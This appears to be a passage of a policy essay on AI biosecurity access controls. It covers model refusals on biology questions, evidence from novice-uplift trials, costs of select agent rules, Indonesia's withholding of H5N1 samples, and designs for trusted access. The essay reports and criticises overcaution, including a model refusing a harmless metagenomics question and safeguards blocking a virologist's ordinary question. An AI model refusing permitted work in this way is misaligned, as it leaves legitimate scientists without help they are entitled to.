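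*Asking open models about molecular biology*, a September 2026 blog post on bede.im by Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, compares substitute models from an ordinary user's perspective. Its subject is clinical metagenomics, which identifies the microbes in a patient's sample from all the DNA in it. Most of that DNA is human, so laboratories try to remove the human DNA first. Quick asked several models to research how one common soap-like chemical helps with this.

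Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick graded the answers, giving Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 85% each and Opus 5 75%. DeepSeek's answer took three and a half minutes and cost five cents, while Opus 5's cost $2.15.

The comparison used one prompt and one grader, who also wrote the question. The two best answers came from open models running at their maximum effort setting, while Opus 5 ran one level lower. At that lower setting, Kimi K3 also scored 75% and DeepSeek only 60%. A ten-point difference between single answers could easily disappear with another question or another grader.

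Even so, one example is enough to show that a refusal can be pointless. The question was harmless, and several other models answered it well, including one from the same company. The example doesn't show that open models would be equally good at the tasks that worry Anthropic. Many models summarise published research well, but helping someone through weeks of failed experiments is much harder.

### Wrong advice in the 2025 trial

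The best evidence on that harder kind of help comes from a laboratory trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how researchers randomly gave 153 novices either AI models or the internet alone and asked them to complete a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The tasks modelled part of the work of producing a virus, and the models ran without their safety classifiers.

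One group used unrestricted models and the other used the obvious substitute, so the trial comes close to measuring the most that refusals could have achieved at the time, which was apparently not much. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that only about 6% of participants completed all three core tasks, and that the models probably did not have a large effect. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

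Some people concluded that hands-on skill was the barrier, and that no chatbot could supply it. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, questioned this after reading participants' conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked closely at one step that required no laboratory skill. Before starting an experiment, participants had to choose a suitable method and the right materials from a supplied collection.

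The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory, and this 21% success rate made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Their notebooks showed that just 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate among those 29 was 41%.

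The models often gave wrong advice at this step. They also did badly on poorly written questions, which novices are especially likely to ask. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes.

The 41% is the highest plausible figure, as they acknowledge, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. The 29 may also have been the more careful participants. A newer model's advice has been checked, but the trial has not been repeated with that model, so nobody yet knows how many more novices would succeed. Still, the 2025 result now looks like poor evidence that AI help will always be weak. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) likewise argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience in the laboratory is an unreliable defence, but they also work at SecureBio, so this is not independent confirmation.

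AI's advantage was already clear for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet, and found that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%. Scale AI, which led the research, reported that refusals did not seem to hinder participants much.

Better advice makes a gate more valuable only if the substitutes have not improved as well. Some invented chances of success for an attacker who never gives up show how this might change over time:

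| | Internet only | Best open model | Restricted model | Most that refusal can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models give poor advice | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| The restricted model improves first | 5% | 6% | 15% | 9 points |
| Open models catch up | 5% | 14% | 15% | 1 point |

Refusal achieves almost nothing in the first row because the models are not dangerous. It also achieves almost nothing in the last row, where the danger is nearly at its highest but the gate can no longer reduce it. A developer that finds its refusals make no difference would need to know which situation it is in.

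### Are gates futile?

One argument against refusing is that it is futile, because a determined person will find another model, perhaps within minutes. If they run an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer has a record of how they use it. Refusing a suspicious user may therefore drive them from a service where someone might notice them to a model that nobody can monitor.

One reply is that small differences in quality add up. As Active Site notes, the chance of completing a series of tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. Suppose that a project has 20 steps, that a restricted model's advice is right 98% of the time and that an open model's is right 90% of the time. If every mistake is fatal, the chances of getting through are

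$$0.98^{20}\approx 67\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.90^{20}\approx 12\%.$$

On any single question, the two models would look almost equally good. Real users can narrow the gap by noticing and correcting some mistakes, but a novice would struggle to do this. Anthropic's bird flu case suggests that the gap matters to trained scientists too, since the researcher got only limited help after turning to weaker models.

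Delay is also useful if someone uses the time to put other safeguards in place. Otherwise, it only postpones the danger. The new American rules on DNA screening, for example, take full effect in October 2027. If open models take until December 2027 to match what restricted models can do in December 2026, anonymous users will gain that ability only after many more suppliers have to check their customers.

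Righetti and colleagues take roughly this view. They say that filtering dangerous data out of open biological models slows or deters attackers but doesn't stop them, and they warn that defences that assume "coding is hard" may not last. They put more trust in controls on new pathogen data and in physical checks such as DNA screening, which an attacker can't get round by changing models. They also recommend trusted access programmes for powerful biological models, because they expect several imperfect barriers to work better than one.

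Refusing a request doesn't end the developer's visibility, because the developer still has a record of the request and can investigate it, as Anthropic did in the chikungunya case. Sending flagged questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic usually does, also gives some users less reason to leave. But it won't keep a user who realises that the answers are worse and has a good alternative, and that user may be the one Anthropic most wants to watch.

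Gates seem worth keeping only where the restricted model is clearly better than anything people can download. Developers could check this by comparing their model with the best open models on the restricted tasks, and repeating the comparison whenever a strong new open model appears. The developers of open models often don't know how dangerous their models are. More than 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests before the release of open biological models, but Righetti and colleagues report that developers carried them out for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

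But the comparison should leave out competitors' hosted models. If each company answered a question because its rivals did, they would all end up answering it, much as competition on price discourages DNA suppliers from screening. A rival can still start refusing, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

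## Costs to legitimate researchers and unequal access

A malicious user who is refused can look for another model or a careless reseller. Honest researchers mostly comply with access controls, so much of the paperwork and delay falls on them, and some give up the work. The best measurements of this burden, though rough, come from research on select agents.

### Papers per million dollars

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, used publication records to look for damage from the new select agent laws. They compared the numbers of papers, authors and collaborations in American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws did not cover, as a control.

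They found less damage than many had predicted. The number of papers per year rose, new authors arrived, and more organisations took part. Research did not retreat into a few institutions that controlled access to the pathogens. Funding also grew after 2001, which probably explains much of this. But authors left the field faster than in the control group, and each dollar produced fewer papers. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the figures:

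| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Since the control also became more expensive, the laws can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the control's increase leaves

$$\frac{17/3}{26/17}\approx 3.7 \text{ for anthrax} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{14/6}{26/17}\approx 1.5 \text{ for Ebola.}$$

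Even these lower figures cannot be attributed entirely to the regulations. Morse, who worked at the CDC, points out that laboratory animals had become more expensive and that animal studies in high-containment laboratories cost a lot. Universities had also begun to charge more of their scientists' salaries to grants, though this presumably affected *Klebsiella* research too. A sudden rise in funding could also reduce papers per dollar, because new laboratories take years to produce results.

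Some of the loss did come from the rules, though nobody has separated that share from the rest. Elizabeth Casman, one of the researchers, told Grant for *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that laboratories were spending research money on guards, walls and security cameras. In surveys in 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had paid for security upgrades out of research funds.

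The effect on foreign collaboration is also less clear than it first appeared. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited work with foreign scientists, but Dias and colleagues found that joint papers with foreign authors increased for Ebola and fell only in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The restrictions should have affected that research least, so the fall may have had another cause.

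### Scientists who left and samples they destroyed

A count of papers misses research that nobody started. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed people at universities, companies and public laboratories about what the rules had led them to give up. When the government made the SARS virus a select agent in 2012, many researchers closed their SARS programmes and moved to unregulated pathogens. Seven years later, a related virus caused the COVID-19 pandemic, though we can't know whether the abandoned work would have helped.

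Twenty-seven institutions also gave up their registrations in 2015, and 16 more did so in 2016, though some had changed their research or moved it elsewhere. Some veterinary laboratories stopped testing for select agents because they feared penalties for paperwork mistakes. This loss of testing could delay the discovery of an outbreak.

Clearance took one to a few months for American citizens but could take much longer for foreigners. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay people who were not yet allowed to work. Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and did not try to measure how common these delays and hiring decisions were.

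The number of people approved for access to select agents fell by about a third, from 13,171 at the end of 2012 to 8,902 at the end of 2024. Part of this decline may be a success, since every person with access is a possible insider threat. The list of agents has also changed, and the totals don't show how many scientists left because of the rules.

Some scientists destroyed their samples. The plant pathologist Anne Vidaver had spent several years studying a bacterium that makes grass poisonous to sheep when the government added it to the list. She could not get money for the required security, so she destroyed her cultures, according to KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011). A government laboratory held duplicates, but Vidaver knew of colleagues who had destroyed unique samples. A survey by Imperiale and Casadevall documented 13 such episodes.

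Imperiale acknowledged that the survey could not show how common the practice was. The CDC said it helps scientists transfer samples and has often paid for shipping. Casadevall replied that busy doctors and researchers rarely have time to arrange a transfer, so destroying the samples is the easiest way to comply.

Most of the people who bore these costs still supported having rules. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated, and respondents considered the FBI's check the most effective part of the system. They complained mainly about how the rules worked.

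### Indonesia's bird flu samples

A country can also object to the terms of access, and it has more bargaining power than a scientist. For decades, countries sent influenza samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), which used them to track the virus and prepare vaccines. Companies could get the samples for free. In late 2006, Indonesia, where bird flu had hit hard, stopped sending its H5N1 samples.

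An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* describes Indonesia's objection that poorer countries were giving away viruses and then could not afford the products made from them. In a pandemic, they could expect to get little vaccine.

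Indonesia withheld H5N1 samples for most of 2007 and resumed some sharing that September, without a settlement. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* called the refusal "potentially dangerous for global public health". That was true, but the virus-sharing system had depended on Indonesia's cooperation while promising it nothing in return.

The settlement came in 2011 with WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that receive them commit to providing vaccines or other benefits in return. The framework covers only influenza. WHO's members are still negotiating a similar system for other pathogens, as an annex to their Pandemic Agreement. In May 2026 they extended the negotiations by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes competing proposals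 from the Africa Group and the European Union. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed May 2027 as the target.

Withholding samples works only while nobody else has them. Brazilian law slowed access to Zika samples in 2016, but negotiating over them became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect their own, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, concludes that tying benefits to samples gives countries unreliable leverage and obstructs science. He proposes that governments impose benefit-sharing obligations when they authorise a product for sale, because manufacturers cannot avoid that step.

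Love's proposal would enforce the bargain better, but the parties would still have to agree to one. If a system depends on the cooperation of people it excludes, those who run it should offer them something before they have a reason to withdraw. AI developers need foreign scientists to respect regional restrictions and report misuse. The scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases had no permitted way to use Claude and went through resellers or hid their location, whereas Indonesia refused openly, so WHO knew what it was missing.

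### Complaints about trusted access

An individual scientist has nothing comparable to withhold from an AI company. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, several people describe being stuck. They chose to complain, and nobody has verified their accounts.

One user, who describes working with OpenAI's tools in genomics and teaching, fears that the restrictions will widen inequalities for scientists in Brazil and other countries with fewer resources. Another, who identifies as a virologist in Taiwan, pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for one. OpenAI's safeguards blocked this user's question about whether the acidity of infected cells changes as a virus replicates. The virologist offered to prove their identity with a staff card or university web page, but found no way to do so and talked of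 switching to other AI services.

An American doctoral student in immunology had the same difficulty, so living in the United States is not enough to avoid it. Both asked OpenAI to check them more closely, and the student proposed a yearly check of individuals that could include their criminal background, academic transcripts and publications.

OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations. The application form does not limit applicants to the United States, though a user in another discussion, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, thought the programme did. Nor does the form require an existing OpenAI account. The Taiwanese virologist's university could apparently apply, then, if someone with authority would sign the contract and accept its duties. This may be a lot to ask of a university for one scientist. A company with three employees might also struggle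 to promise "separation of duties for privileged roles".

OpenAI's special access scheme is harder to enter because an institution needs an OpenAI account representative from whom to request an application.

The companies have done more to lower prices for researchers. OpenAI plans to give 100,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 subscriptions, free or discounted for a year. Only the head of a research group can register, so a student needs a supervisor who will do it. A free subscription also doesn't lift the restrictions on biology.

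### NTI's managed access framework

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, NTI, 2026) proposes checks that an individual could pass. It draws on interviews with developers and other experts, and is designed for specialised biological tools, not general chatbots. Its two principles are that restrictions should rise with a tool's risk and that developers should balance security against equitable access.

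| Risk of the tool | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2: low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3: medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

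Users count as identifiable and legitimate if they confirm an email address or phone number and show a link to a relevant institution or group. Users who must also have a reason for access go through a stronger identity check, such as a video call or official document, and show that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer checks funding documents or asks a colleague who knows the plans.

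Hosting a tool lowers the requirement by one step because the developer can watch how people use it and keep its safeguards in place. Hosting also helps people who lack the computers or skills to run the model themselves. Chatbots are already hosted, so if developers applied the same scheme to them, the Taiwanese virologist could probably qualify even for high-risk material with an identity document and a publication record, without the university having to sign a contract.

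Carter and Butchello warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They therefore allow a "reasonable explanation" to replace some credentials. One of their interviewees wanted a person to help judge what applicants submit, rather than leaving it to automated checks.

Flexibility also gives a dishonest applicant more room to invent an explanation. That risk is acceptable for a moderately dangerous tool, but for the most dangerous ones a reviewer should probably require evidence that is harder to fake, such as a call to the applicant's colleague using contact details the reviewer found independently.

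Manual review would not be very expensive for a large company. If 100,000 researchers applied and one in ten needed an hour of a reviewer's time, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, about a year's work for six full-time staff. A university laboratory that had built one useful tool could not afford even part of that. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that would host tools and check users for many developers.

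### Appeals, deadlines and published figures

Biology has some version of most of the procedures that would make a gate fairer. The AI programmes have few of them.

| Measure | Example in biology | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from individuals | The FBI checks each person, but a registered laboratory must submit the name | No | Open to life-science professionals |
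| Review for people without standard credentials | IBBIS accepts other evidence when a laboratory has no formal approval process | OpenAI can request more documents, but describes no separate route | None announced |
| Appeal | People refused select agent access can appeal | None in the terms | None announced |
| Deadline for a decision | 90 days for ordinary federal reviews, as a target | None in the terms | None announced |
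| Published decisions | Yearly totals of approved and restricted people | None in the terms | None announced |

The terms instead let OpenAI suspend or end access "in its sole discretion". A company needs to be able to act quickly when it suspects misuse, but it could still review the decision afterwards.

More than a third of the select agent programme's appeals decided by 2009 succeeded on factual mistakes alone, which supports allowing appeals against AI refusals. An AI company should also consider evidence about an applicant's circumstances, such as why a scientist has no institutional email address. It would have to give a reason for refusing, and a general one, such as an unconfirmed affiliation, would help an honest applicant without telling an attacker much.

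Delays can harm research as much as refusals do. Perkel's *'Select agent' clearances delayed* reports that agencies had completed only about half of the necessary inspections shortly before a compliance deadline for the rules that followed the 2002 law. Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes how the clearance process halted research on valley fever, a lung disease, during an epidemic in Arizona. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that in 1998 she waited about a month to enter the highest-security laboratory. By 2010, newcomers were waiting six to nine months just to begin training at the level below, partly because of the Army's own rules.

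If the company misses its deadline for deciding on an application, a sensible default would be to give the applicant temporary access to moderately sensitive material while a senior reviewer takes over the case. Select agent laboratories do something similar when they use lower-security rooms to train new staff who are waiting for clearance. Temporary access would be better than automatic approval, which would reward an attacker for submitting a complicated application, or automatic refusal, which would let the company ignore difficult cases.

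Approval rates can mislead if many people never apply. Suppose 1,000 honest researchers need access, but only 600 work for organisations willing to sign the contract, and the company approves 95% of those. It could truthfully publish a 95% approval rate even though only 570 of the 1,000 had access. It should also publish waiting times, the number of unfinished applications, and results by country and type of institution.

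### The privacy cost of verification

Verification links a scientist's name to every question they ask. Those questions may reveal an unpublished idea or a company's next drug, and some research is politically sensitive. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their interests would make them targets for intimidation or funding cuts. US officials have described threats against staff linked to gain-of-function research, so such fears are reasonable.

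Who keeps the records also matters. Carter and Butchello note that foreign scientists might have difficulty using a platform run by the US government. Keeping the records with the user's employer, as Anthropic's new storage system does by default, protects scientists from the developer, but not from a hostile employer or a government that can compel the employer to hand over the records.

A developer could reduce the danger by keeping scientists' identities separate from their questions. An independent organisation would check each scientist's identity and issue a credential showing only their level of access, while the developer would see the questions under a pseudonym. The developer could still notice a worrying pattern across one account, and the two organisations would combine their records only after a serious alert. This would slow investigations, and someone would have to decide which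 governments could demand a scientist's name.
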